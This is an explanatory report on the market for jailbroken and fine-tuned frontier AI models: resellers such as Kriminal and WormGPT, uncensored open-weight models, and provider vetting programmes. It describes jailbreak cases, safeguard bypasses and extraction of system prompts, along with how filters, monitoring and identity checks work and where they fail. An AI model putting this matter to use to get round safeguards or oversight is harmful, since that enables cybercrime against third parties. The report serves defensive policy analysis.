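# Who can misuse frontier AI models: access controls on people who fine-tune or jailbreak them

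## What jailbreaking and fine-tuning change in a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The companies that offer them try to prevent harmful use, and a mainstream chatbot will normally refuse a request for working attack code. Some people know how to get past such refusals, and some of them sell that skill or what they make with it. One seller is Kriminal, a website that promises answers with no filters and charges $12.99 a month for about 200 messages. If the site works as advertised, customers who couldn't get past a chatbot's refusals themselves can get answers to requests that other services refused.

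Kriminal has no model of its own and mostly resells other companies' models with a jailbreak added. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* lists the suppliers, which researchers at the security company Malwarebytes identified by reading the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Kriminal rents Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, for most of the work, routes some requests to models from Mistral and Meta, and offers Anthropic's Claude for long documents, though the code does not show how the operators obtain Claude. The tool also named Grok when the researchers asked what it was, but they treated this as weak evidence because operators can make a service report whatever they like.

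Jailbreaking means getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, without changing the model itself. Safeguards are the trained refusals, automatic filters, monitoring and account rules that a provider uses to stop harmful use. A jailbreak works until the provider learns to block it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, which produces an altered copy that behaves differently for everyone who uses it. Most fine-tuning has nothing to do with misuse (a hospital might tune a model on its own discharge letters so that drafts follow the house style), but the same process can weaken or remove refusals.

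### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model stays on the provider's computers. Customers reach it through a chat application or an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Because every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can add protections at several points.

The innermost layer is the trained refusal. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests by default, using examples of refusals and rewards for refusing. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. The model still has whatever knowledge it would need to comply, which is why jailbreaking and fine-tuning can both work. Developers have made refusals harder to bypass. OpenAI's *Path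 to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra, a model the company was then preparing to release, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

The next safeguard is filters, which are separate AI systems that read the request, the answer or both and block what looks dangerous. They are usually smaller models called classifiers, and some can cut an answer off while the main model is still producing it. Filters sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow dangerous ones, so a provider has to choose which error it prefers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with cybersecurity filters set to block many requests that were probably harmless and allow only those that looked very clearly safe, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This blocked some of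 programmers' legitimate work. Anthropic also released the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5. The safeguards therefore determine whether a customer can use the model to break into software.

Account monitoring works more slowly than filters that judge a single exchange. It looks for patterns across many exchanges, often after the fact, and the provider can respond by restricting or closing the account. Anthropic combines automated detection with human reviewers. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitoring systems consider more context. Monitoring depends on records, so it has much less data on customers with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps no record of requests and answers.

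A jailbreaker faces all of these layers. Even if the model doesn't refuse, a filter can catch the request or the answer, and a successful jailbreak still leaves traces in an account that the provider can close. Anthropic nonetheless thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and prefers to assess how much each jailbreak unlocks. A minor jailbreak unlocks something the filters blocked only as a precaution, a narrow one unlocks a single harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale at the start of July 2026, it knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. This is the company's judgement of its own product, though it reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

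Unlike jailbreaking, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model's refusals depend on those parameters, but the provider's filters and monitoring do not. Researchers from Stanford and three other institutions found that fine-tuning weakened the refusals of both a hosted model and a freely downloadable one, sometimes when the person tuning it did not intend this. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) concludes that letting customers fine-tune a hosted model brings its risk much closer to that of a downloadable one. That seems right for refusals, but it is less convincing when the provider still filters the tuned model's answers and monitors the account. The provider can also screen the training examples beforehand, although this catches only part of the problem.

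Providers can also stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI notified developers on 7 May 2026 of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning. According to an email that a customer quoted in the company's developer forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

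### Who controls a hosted model and who controls an open-weight one

An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once someone has a copy, control over the model is divided quite differently.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The provider holds them; a customer may tune a copy if the provider allows it | The person with the copy can change them at will |
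| Trained refusals | The provider sets them and can strengthen them | They come with the download, and the holder can train them away |
| Filters | The provider runs them on every request | The holder decides whether to run any |
| Records and accounts | The provider sees use and can close the account | The original developer sees nothing |
| Withdrawal | The provider can fix, restrict or retire the model | Nobody can recall a copy |

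Jailbreaking has little purpose in the right-hand column, since a person who can retrain a model has no need to trick it. Sellers of criminal tools are also harder to stop when they have the model's weights. By 2025, criminals had begun selling tools built on Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A security researcher named Simonovich told The Record that year that xAI could in theory identify the Grok-based tools and revoke their API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model, though he expected a cat-and-mouse game. The Mixtral-based tools could not be cut off this way, because the sellers could run the model on their own machines.

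Google investigated Xanthorox, a toolkit that sellers on underground forums advertised as a self-hosted custom AI for writing malware, and found that it ran on commercial products, including Gemini. Google then disabled every account it had linked to the service, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

An open-weight model can also be offered as a hosted service. Kriminal gets Llama, Meta's open-weight model, through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. Anyone could download Llama and run it without supervision, but Kriminal's operators rent it, so their supplier can cut them off.

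### Four people with overlapping skills

An ordinary user who breaks a provider's rules has no special skill. They ask for something the policy forbids, perhaps with a trick copied from a web forum, and the model either refuses or happens to answer. Copying a jailbreak does not make someone a specialist, which here means a person skilled in fine-tuning or jailbreaking models, whether honest or not.

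Some specialists misuse models for their own ends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the closest documented case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist who in spring 2026 ran Claude on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist targeted 42 European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and breached at least 14 of them. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist's skill was in building a system of AI agents around the model, which is related to jailbreaking but not quite the same. The hacktivist published stolen records in searchable form, which let other people exploit the records but didn't give them the ability to carry out further intrusions.

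Some specialists sell that ability to others as instructions, access, an altered model or finished work. Kriminal's operators are an example. Selling access doesn't prove skill, however, and some resellers, who sell access they have bought, borrowed or stolen, deliver nothing. Anthropic also describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap Claude access, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

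Honest testers may know exactly what the seller knows, but they differ in having permission and in where they send their findings. Companies hire testers to attack their models before release, and Anthropic takes reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that pays or credits researchers for finding flaws. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. The report reached the US government, which imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

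One person can fill two of these roles. An extortionist whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters criminal collective claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies under attack, through legitimate reporting programmes. A record of honest reports is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence that a person can be trusted.

### Why the seller matters most

The Amazon episode also shows that a successful jailbreak may give an attacker very little. Anthropic tested weaker and older models, including some from competitors, on the same material and found that they could identify the same software flaws. It later proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond tools already available, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack,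 and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find would score zero on the last criterion.

A seller changes only the last two scores. The jailbreak is no stronger than before, but the buyer no longer has to find it or learn to use it. Anthropic's scale separates expertise in attacking computers from expertise in using language models, and Kriminal's customers don't need the second. Some of them may already be competent criminals who lacked only the second. Others may have neither kind of expertise and will get less from the answers.

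When Anthropic shuts out a lone hacktivist, it stops one campaign, but a seller can equip as many buyers as will pay. Kriminal's operators claim on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users. Sellers should be good targets because closing one interrupts all the customers who depend on it. But ThreatDown expects Kriminal to be hard to remove, because the hosting company, the payment processor and each model provider can see only their own part of the business. A seller who loses one supplier may also find another or switch to an open-weight model.

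### Dual-use work and the controls on people

Filters alone cannot deal with sellers because some work is dual-use, meaning that it serves defenders and attackers alike. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a programmer who wants to repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, or from a thief who has copied the code and wants a way in, and the correct answer is the same for both. Anthropic faces the same difficulty with penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's systems with the client's consent. It holds that whether an attack is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose authorisation. For Fable 5, it intended to block penetration testing until it had better ways of limiting access to people it knew to be acting properly.

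Several controls try to supply that missing context or act on it. Vetting checks a customer's identity, purpose and authority before granting access. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak programme asks security professionals for identification and an account of their work, according to its *Request Daybreak Access* page. Access tiers set which models a customer may use and how much the safeguards block, so a verified defender can do more than an anonymous user. Limits on fine-tuning restrict who may alter a hosted model and which training examples they may use. Monitoring continues after a customer is approved, and may reveal that the account has begun to serve people who were not vetted. Contracts forbid customers from passing the capability on, and lawsuits and criminal law can be used against sellers who would simply open another account if theirs were closed.

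## Who sells this expertise, and what buyers get

Kriminal's customers pay for answers. They never receive a model or learn how to jailbreak one, so they depend on the site staying up. Other sellers provide something that lasts longer, and whether anyone can take it back depends largely on what the buyer received.

Transfer of capability means a specialist giving a buyer instructions, access, an altered model or finished work that the buyer could not have obtained alone. Selling a trick that the buyer could have found with a search engine does not count. Research on misuse often uses a looser measure called uplift. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, measures uplift by how far an answer helps someone achieve what would have been impossible, slower or less dependable without the model. A tool that only saves a competent criminal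 an afternoon therefore gives uplift but transfers no capability. Confident but useless answers provide neither, which matters because this market has many frauds.

| Form | What the buyer holds afterwards | Whether anyone can cut the seller off |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A text to use on the buyer's own account | Rarely, but the model's provider can block the technique and close the buyer's account |
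| Access to a model with weakened safeguards | A login that lasts as long as the seller's service | Yes, if the seller rents a hosted model; much harder if the seller runs an open-weight one |
| An altered model | A copy of the parameters | Stopping the seller has no effect on copies already delivered |
| Hired labour | Finished work, such as code, a fake website or images | A provider can close the worker's account, but the buyer keeps the work |

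### Instructions

In June 2026, a user of the criminal forum Exploit mentioned that sellers were offering low-cost jailbreak prompts through Telegram channels and bots, according to *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a bulletin from the security company ZeroFox. ZeroFox also found a Telegram user who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but gave no prices. It found no Telegram offers of jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released a week earlier. These are only claims, and the bulletin includes no tests of whether any of the prompts worked.

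A jailbreak prompt that works may not work for long. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied criminal forums using an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They ran a computer analysis of 97,895 threads that touched on AI, from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. In 2026 the jailbreaks became more elaborate, which the researchers attribute to AI companies' success in blocking simpler ones.

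Many sellers offer access by subscription, perhaps because a purchased prompt stops working once the provider fixes the weakness it exploits. A subscriber can leave it to the seller to find a replacement.

### Access to a model with weakened safeguards

Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University made the earliest systematic count of these services in *Malla* (2024). They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums with 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings posted between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised a criminal service built on a language model, and these led to 14 distinct services from 11 vendors. The team also found 198 free chatbots that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages, on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot.

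The researchers then tried to obtain all 14 services, asking first for a free trial copy and paying if the vendor refused. They got nine. The vendors of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and sent nothing, and the vendor of DarkBERT became suspicious when asked how well it performed and declined to sell. Some of the nine did what the sellers promised. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, for example, were good at producing malicious code that compiled and evaded antivirus scanners.

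Most of the services depended on somebody else's model, which made them fragile. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired two of its older models in January 2024. Two more became unreachable when the sites hosting them closed. By March 2024, four of the nine still worked. OpenAI did not retire the models to stop criminals, but doing so closed more of these services than any deliberate measure that Lin and colleagues recorded. The researchers notified Poe and FlowGPT, the websites hosting the free chatbots, in autumn 2023, but 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available the following March.

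WormGPT is the only service whose revenue anyone has measured. Lin and colleagues found 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, to two cryptocurrency addresses that it used between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The amounts matched its advertised prices. Of the total, $26,783 came from 27 bitcoin payments averaging nearly $1,000. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), an analysis for the security company Cato Networks, lists the original WormGPT's prices as €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private set-up for about €5,000. At those prices, at least a few buyers must have paid for more than a one-year subscription.

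Buyers may have received no capability for some of the $28,325 they paid. WormGPT's makers announced on 8 August 2023 that they were closing, five weeks before the last payment arrived, and the Indiana researchers and other customers complained that they had paid for nothing.

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product was gone. Simonovich gained access to two Telegram chatbots whose sellers had advertised them as WormGPT on BreachForums, another criminal forum, in October 2024 and February 2025. When he asked, both wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting Windows passwords. He then pressed each one to reveal its instructions and underlying model. One answered that it was Grok. The other's hidden instructions mentioned Mixtral, and it gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. As with Kriminal, what a chatbot says about itself is weak evidence, although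 a seller would have had little reason to plant matching architectural details.

*An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a survey by Ciancaglini and Sancho for the security company Trend Micro, found that by the end of 2025 the dominant product was "jailbreak-as-a-service", in which customers subscribe to a commercial model that the seller keeps jailbroken. The survey found no models that criminals had built themselves and ran on their own infrastructure. This makes economic sense, because training a competitive model from scratch costs far more than renting one and getting past its safeguards.

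Xanthorox's operator charged $300 a month for what was supposed to be an uncensored model on private machines, but Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that it was disguising requests and passing them to mainstream providers. Google closed the accounts behind it, but Xanthorox stayed on the market. Months later, in June 2026, researchers examined its storefront and three others (Kriminal, DadGPT and a site using the WormGPT name) for ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026). In the code and network records that each site exposes to visitors, they kept finding the same legitimate suppliers, including Cloudflare, Google Cloud, xAI and Anthropic. A storefront can survive the loss of a supplier, although an open storefront doesn't prove that customers still get anything.

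Surveys disagree about how settled this market is. Ciancaglini and Sancho saw it consolidating around a few lasting sellers, after a period when new brands appeared every week. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), published in June by Rapid7, another security company, describes a volatile trade in which many services are short-lived or deceptive and often change their names after failing. Both could be right if a few brands persist while small ones come and go. Rapid7 puts entry-level memberships at a few dozen dollars and professional systems in the thousands, but treats all prices as indicative because fraud, takedowns and rebranding keep changing them.

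#### Kriminal's price list

Kriminal has five plans, from a limited free plan to one that costs $99 a month for about 1,800 messages. Its operators also charge by the task. According to ThreatDown, compiling a dossier on a person from public sources costs between 55 and 90 cents, and tracing a cryptocurrency payment costs 12 cents. Subscribers can connect the service to ordinary programming tools, and the top plan adds four assistants for jobs such as tracing money, writing attack code and constructing false identities. Customers get more than a chatbot with its refusals removed, but they lose access to all of it if the service shuts down.

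Kriminal's operators deny on a cybercrime network that it is a jailbreak around someone else's API, but the site's own code contradicts this. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that the code is the only evidence of Claude's part in the service.

Kriminal's choice of main supplier may also reflect cost. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI found that the price of reliably defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models, and that Grok 4.5's were among the cheaper to defeat (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

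The business looks small by the operators' figures. On their homepage, they claim more than 18,400 messages, or about eight per claimed active user. Even the cheapest paid plan allows about 200 messages a month, so unless the figures cover only a short period, most of these users are probably trying the free plan or have hardly used what they bought.

Reselling Grok also breaks its acceptable use policy, which bans both jailbreaking and reselling the model's answers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). When that article appeared in August, neither Kriminal nor its supplier had said publicly whether the supplier had acted against the accounts. Other resellers avoid paying a supplier by using stolen accounts or keys. Microsoft has sued a network it calls Storm-2139 over this kind of trade.

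| Service | Advertised price | What investigators found | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT (2023) | $90 a month | A working service on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Lin and colleagues |
| WolfGPT (2023) | $150 once | A working service on an older OpenAI model, until OpenAI retired it | Lin and colleagues |
| BLACKHATGPT (2023) | $199 a month | No access after payment | Lin and colleagues |
| Xanthorox (2025) | $300 a month | Commercial models behind a claim of self-hosting | Ciancaglini and Sancho; Google Threat Intelligence Group |
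| GhostGPT (2026) | $50 a week | Little independent evidence about what it can do | ThreatDown for the price; Rapid7 |
| Kriminal (2026) | Free to $99 a month | Mostly Grok, with a jailbreak added | ThreatDown |

### Altered models

Unlike most of its successors, the original WormGPT could not have been shut down by an AI provider, because it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI published in 2021. The project closed on 8 August 2023, the day the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator, and its makers blamed media attention. Some customers had the option of the €5,000 private set-up. If that meant a copy on the customer's own machine, the closure would not have affected it.

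A buyer can get an altered model for free. In July 2026, researchers for ThreatDown counted 6,644 models that publishers had labelled with words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered" on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. People and programs had downloaded them about 22 million times in 30 days. Publishers added 89 such models in October 2025, 822 in April 2026, then roughly 600 a month in May and June. Removing a model's refusals takes specialist knowledge, but downloading the result does not, so one specialist can equip thousands of people without dealing with them.

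The researchers relied on the publishers' own labels, and their total doesn't measure how well any of the models work. The number of downloads also doesn't show how many people use the models, let alone how many are criminals. Plenty of people want a model that doesn't refuse so they can write fiction, do research or satisfy their curiosity.

ThreatDown nevertheless thinks a criminal would easily choose a free model that nobody can monitor over GhostGPT at $50 a week. But Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-source models take considerable expertise and computing power to run. The forum users whom Hughes and colleagues studied had begun sharing ways to jailbreak models that run offline, but these models were slower and of much lower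 quality. By contrast, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes criminals in the first half of 2026 as already running ready-made tools on their own infrastructure.

Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, may be seeing more capable people than those who post on low-level forums. For ordinary criminals, the evidence favours Walton's view, at least for now. But his point depends on a gap in quality and convenience, and Axios also reports that open-weight models are approaching the leading hosted models in hacking ability.

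Some altered models stay on their provider's computers. Ciancaglini and Sancho believe that Xanthorox used a fine-tuned version of Gemini, which would have stayed on Google's. Xanthorox's customers would then have had access to the model but no copy of it, and could have lost that access when Google closed the accounts.

### Hired labour

Some buyers would rather hire a specialist than subscribe to a service. Researchers at the security company Sophos have seen more underground posts since 1 January 2026 offering to hire or partner with people who can use AI on someone else's behalf. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes several forum users who had previously recruited programmers and con artists and were now advertising for prompt engineers, people skilled at writing instructions for AI models. Simonovich had already mentioned signs in 2025 that criminals were recruiting AI experts to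 build custom models.

Sophos doesn't say how many posts it found, and an advertisement doesn't show that anyone took the job or did it well. Demand for such people also doesn't show how scarce they are. Flashpoint, by contrast, saw the trade moving away from public outsourcing and towards packaged tools. Both accounts could be right if criminals no longer need help getting a model to run but still want help using it in an attack. Neither company has published enough data to settle the question.

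Buyers who hire someone receive finished work and can need very little knowledge of AI. One 2023 forum post collected by Hughes and colleagues offered fake nude images of any woman, made with an AI system that the seller had built with three partners, at $1 for one picture or $75 for 90. Customers never used the model themselves, and a provider that closed the seller's account could not have retrieved the pictures. The researchers suggest tracking the prices of such services over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work, reasoning that people pay for what they can't easily make themselves.

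### What the market evidence leaves open

Fraud distorts almost every figure above. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in scams in 2026, many involving sellers who pretended to resell access to Claude. Good reviews give buyers little protection. Sophos describes two sellers of AI access who were new to the forums, yet other users quickly endorsed them, and the posts don't show whether those users were satisfied customers or accomplices.

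The number of buyers is also unclear. The Indiana team's 84 payments are the only figures here that come from financial records, and one customer may have made several. The other figures measure interest. One of the WormGPT imitations had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members, and the criminal chatbots on FlowGPT averaged more than 10,600 uses each, against about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary ones. The number of products depends on who is counting and what they include. Lin's team found 14 paid services in 2023. Two years later, in The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Dave Tyson of Apollo Information Systems spoke of hundreds of uncensored models on the dark web.

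The security companies that publish most of these surveys also sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes and colleagues warn that such firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. ThreatDown, for instance, tells readers they have six months to prepare and offers them products for doing so. But the same companies have repeatedly found that supposedly custom criminal models were rented commercial ones and that some services had nothing behind them. These findings deserve more trust than forecasts or general talk of an industrial-scale threat, because they make the threat sound less exotic and rest on code, network traffic and purchases that others could check.

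Hughes and colleagues' forum study, the best check on the companies' accounts, found long threads speculating about criminal AI and many requests for free access, but no significant evidence of novices using the jailbroken services to learn or to build working tools. Interest in the specialised services has declined since early 2024, as users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. People who claimed to have developed one much-reported service wrote that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get similar or better results with a well-known jailbreak. By the definition above, the service transferred no capability to customers who could have used such a jailbreak themselves.

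Forum posts are also incomplete evidence, because successful criminals have good reasons to keep quiet and professional groups may not use these forums at all. The study's computer analysis failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads in six forum sections devoted to AI. The researchers reply that real gains should have left more trace, since skill brings status on these forums and AI is an excellent selling point. That argument is persuasive for beginners and small-time sellers, but less so for a specialist with one wealthy client, who would have no reason to post about the work.

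There is little proof of harm either. None of the market studies traces a sale to a victim. ThreatDown describes a serious attack in early 2026 on several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility, but the attacker used Claude and OpenAI's models, and ThreatDown mentions no seller. Investigators have shown that working products exist and that people pay for them, but nobody knows how many crimes buyers have committed that they could not have committed otherwise.

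### Hard cases

Suppose a company hires a consultant to adapt an open-weight model for security testing and asks for a version that no longer refuses. The consultant looks the company up, does the work and sends the file, but the company turns out to be a front for a gang of fraudsters. This transfers capability to the gang, which could not have made the model itself. The consultant's good faith matters a great deal for blame, and perhaps for legal liability, but the gang still has the model. If the consultant had kept the file and given the client a login, they could have monitored how the client used the model and cut off access. An honest specialist with doubts about a client therefore has a reason to provide access without handing over the file.

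Jailbreaks published for free are harder to classify. On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, a Russian-speaking user of the forum ReHub claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions on security topics. ZeroFox reports that the user shared the complete jailbreak file with an explanation. The claim may have been exaggerated, but if the file worked, it makes more sense to count its recipients as buyers even though nobody paid, because a free post can reach far more people than a sale.

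Once the file is on a forum, buying it from a reseller adds capability only for someone who could not have found and used it alone.

Finally, a testing firm may deliver only a report. A bank pays the firm to attack its network, and the firm uses a model with weakened safeguards, finds a way in and writes up the flaw. The bank never receives the model or the jailbreak, but it receives finished work that it could not have produced, so the definition covers the sale. It should, since an impostor who hired the firm in the bank's name would receive the same report and could use it to break in. The sale is legitimate because the bank has authority over its own network, which cannot be established from the report. A report that gives only a pass or a fail, or that describes flaws the bank has already repaired, would be of little use to either client for an attack.

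## Vetting: who the customer is, what they want and what they may do

A firm hired to test a bank's security has to confirm that its client really is the bank before it starts, because it can't tell from the finished report. AI providers are in a similar position when someone asks for a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because it is dual-use, but security professionals can apply for versions that block less, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

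A provider vetting such an applicant needs to know whether the applicant is who they say they are, whether their purpose is legitimate, and whether they are authorised to do this to this particular target. Similarly, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that, before it could widen access, the company wanted more confidence in who was using the model, which systems they were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

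### Why one true answer does not settle the others

A provider that verifies a customer's identity learns little about what the customer intends to do. The extortionist whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters collective could presumably have produced a genuine passport. Knowing the customer's name does give the provider someone to ban or report, which may deter some people.

Good intentions don't give someone authority either. Suppose a security researcher, using her own name, worries about her local hospital and probes its network without asking. Her identity is real and she wants to help, but the hospital never agreed to the test and may have to deal with the disruption. An employee might have permission to test the payroll system but use the test as cover for copying salary data to sell. A freelance tester might have a valid contract and the client's full consent but sign in through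 a friend's account, so that the provider's records name the wrong person.

OpenAI requires approved cybersecurity users to accept an abuse policy that distinguishes between dual-use work done with malicious intent, work done without authorisation, and work that exceeds the authorisation given.

The answers also go out of date at different speeds. A person's identity hardly changes, so a provider can check it once. Their purpose can change after approval. Authority applies to a particular target and may end when a contract does, so a provider that wanted proof would have to ask again for every job. In practice, applicants prove their identity but mostly just state that they have authority.

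### Two applications to Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an independent bug hunter, who looks for flaws in companies' software and reports them for a reward, can apply only for Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers. She needs a paid plan and a physical, government-issued photo ID. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences. She then describes her work and accepts the terms, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

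A penetration-testing firm wants Red Team Access, the middle tier, which covers authorised attacks on live systems. One administrator applies for everybody at the firm through a business account.

| | Bug hunter, Defense Access | Testing firm, Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie | The same from the person applying, plus the firm's legal name, address and registration number |
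| Purpose | A description of her work | A description of the firm's work, plus one outside proof that it does such work |
| Authority | Her agreement to keep to her own systems and the rules of bounty programmes | The firm's agreement to test only systems it is authorised to assess |
| Account security | A second proof at sign-in besides the password, and new API keys at least every seven days | Sign-in that resists phishing, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, and background checks |
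| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower |

The firm can submit any of several outside proofs, all in its own name. It can show that it belongs to FIRST, an international forum of security incident teams, or that it holds a recognised testing accreditation. It can also show a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws, or the right to assign numbers in that catalogue.

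A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services and at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the previous 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

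The bug hunter doesn't have to match any of this, although Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify an individual researcher. Such a record is better evidence of her purpose than what she writes on the form.

Anthropic asks companies' in-house red teams, and government ones, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It doesn't list that confirmation among the evidence for testing firms, where authority matters most because they spend most of their time attacking other people's systems. The rule against unauthorised testing still applies to these firms, but Anthropic relies on them to obey it.

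Red Team approval to use Claude covers only a firm's internal work by default, so the firm must apply again for each service it sells to clients. Each application explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Only the firm's staff may use the model. Clients receive finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never write prompts or see the model's raw output. This keeps clients from becoming unvetted users, but the firm still has to vet them itself.

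### What OpenAI asks, and what a passkey proves

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a more permissive Red tier. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18 and hold an eligible paid plan. They must also secure their account with a physical key before OpenAI will check their identity. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

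Organisations go through a separate intake, in which OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, the work they want to do and the workspace they will use. OpenAI publishes these categories but, unlike Anthropic, does not list the certificates and memberships that will satisfy a reviewer. It also weighs how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, so an honest applicant with a modest project could do badly on this criterion.

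The physical key holds a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces the password. When someone registers a key, it creates a pair of linked codes, gives the public one to the website and keeps the private one. At each sign-in, the website sends a new challenge, the person touches the key, and the key signs the challenge with the private code. The website then checks the signature against the public code. Each credential works only at one web address, so a fake sign-in page can't steal anything it could use to sign in. This is why FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* describes the key as something a phishing email can't steal.

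OpenAI doesn't accept passkeys that synchronise between devices for this purpose, so a physical key makes it harder to share an account among several people or to break into a vetted person's account remotely. The lone hacktivist whom Anthropic shut out in 2026 was using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

But a passkey proves only that someone has the registered key, not that the requests come from the person in the passport photo. That person can lend the key or type in a buyer's requests. A passkey also doesn't show what the customer intends to do or whether they have permission to attack a target.

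The protection also has gaps after sign-in. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes a dilemma for automated use of the model. If every request needs a touch of the key, a person has to be present and automated work may stop. If some requests don't, a thief who steals an open session may be able to use it without the key.

In August 2026, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and then removed access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited the people affected to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. At that time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and support staff could not explain individual results. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

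### Genuine documents, hidden users

Identity checks are much less effective against a real person who takes the check for somebody else than against forged documents and invented people. Anthropic offers Claude in Indonesia but not in China, and in December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an investigation by the journalist Francis Cheng of Indonesians who earn money by opening accounts for Chinese buyers.

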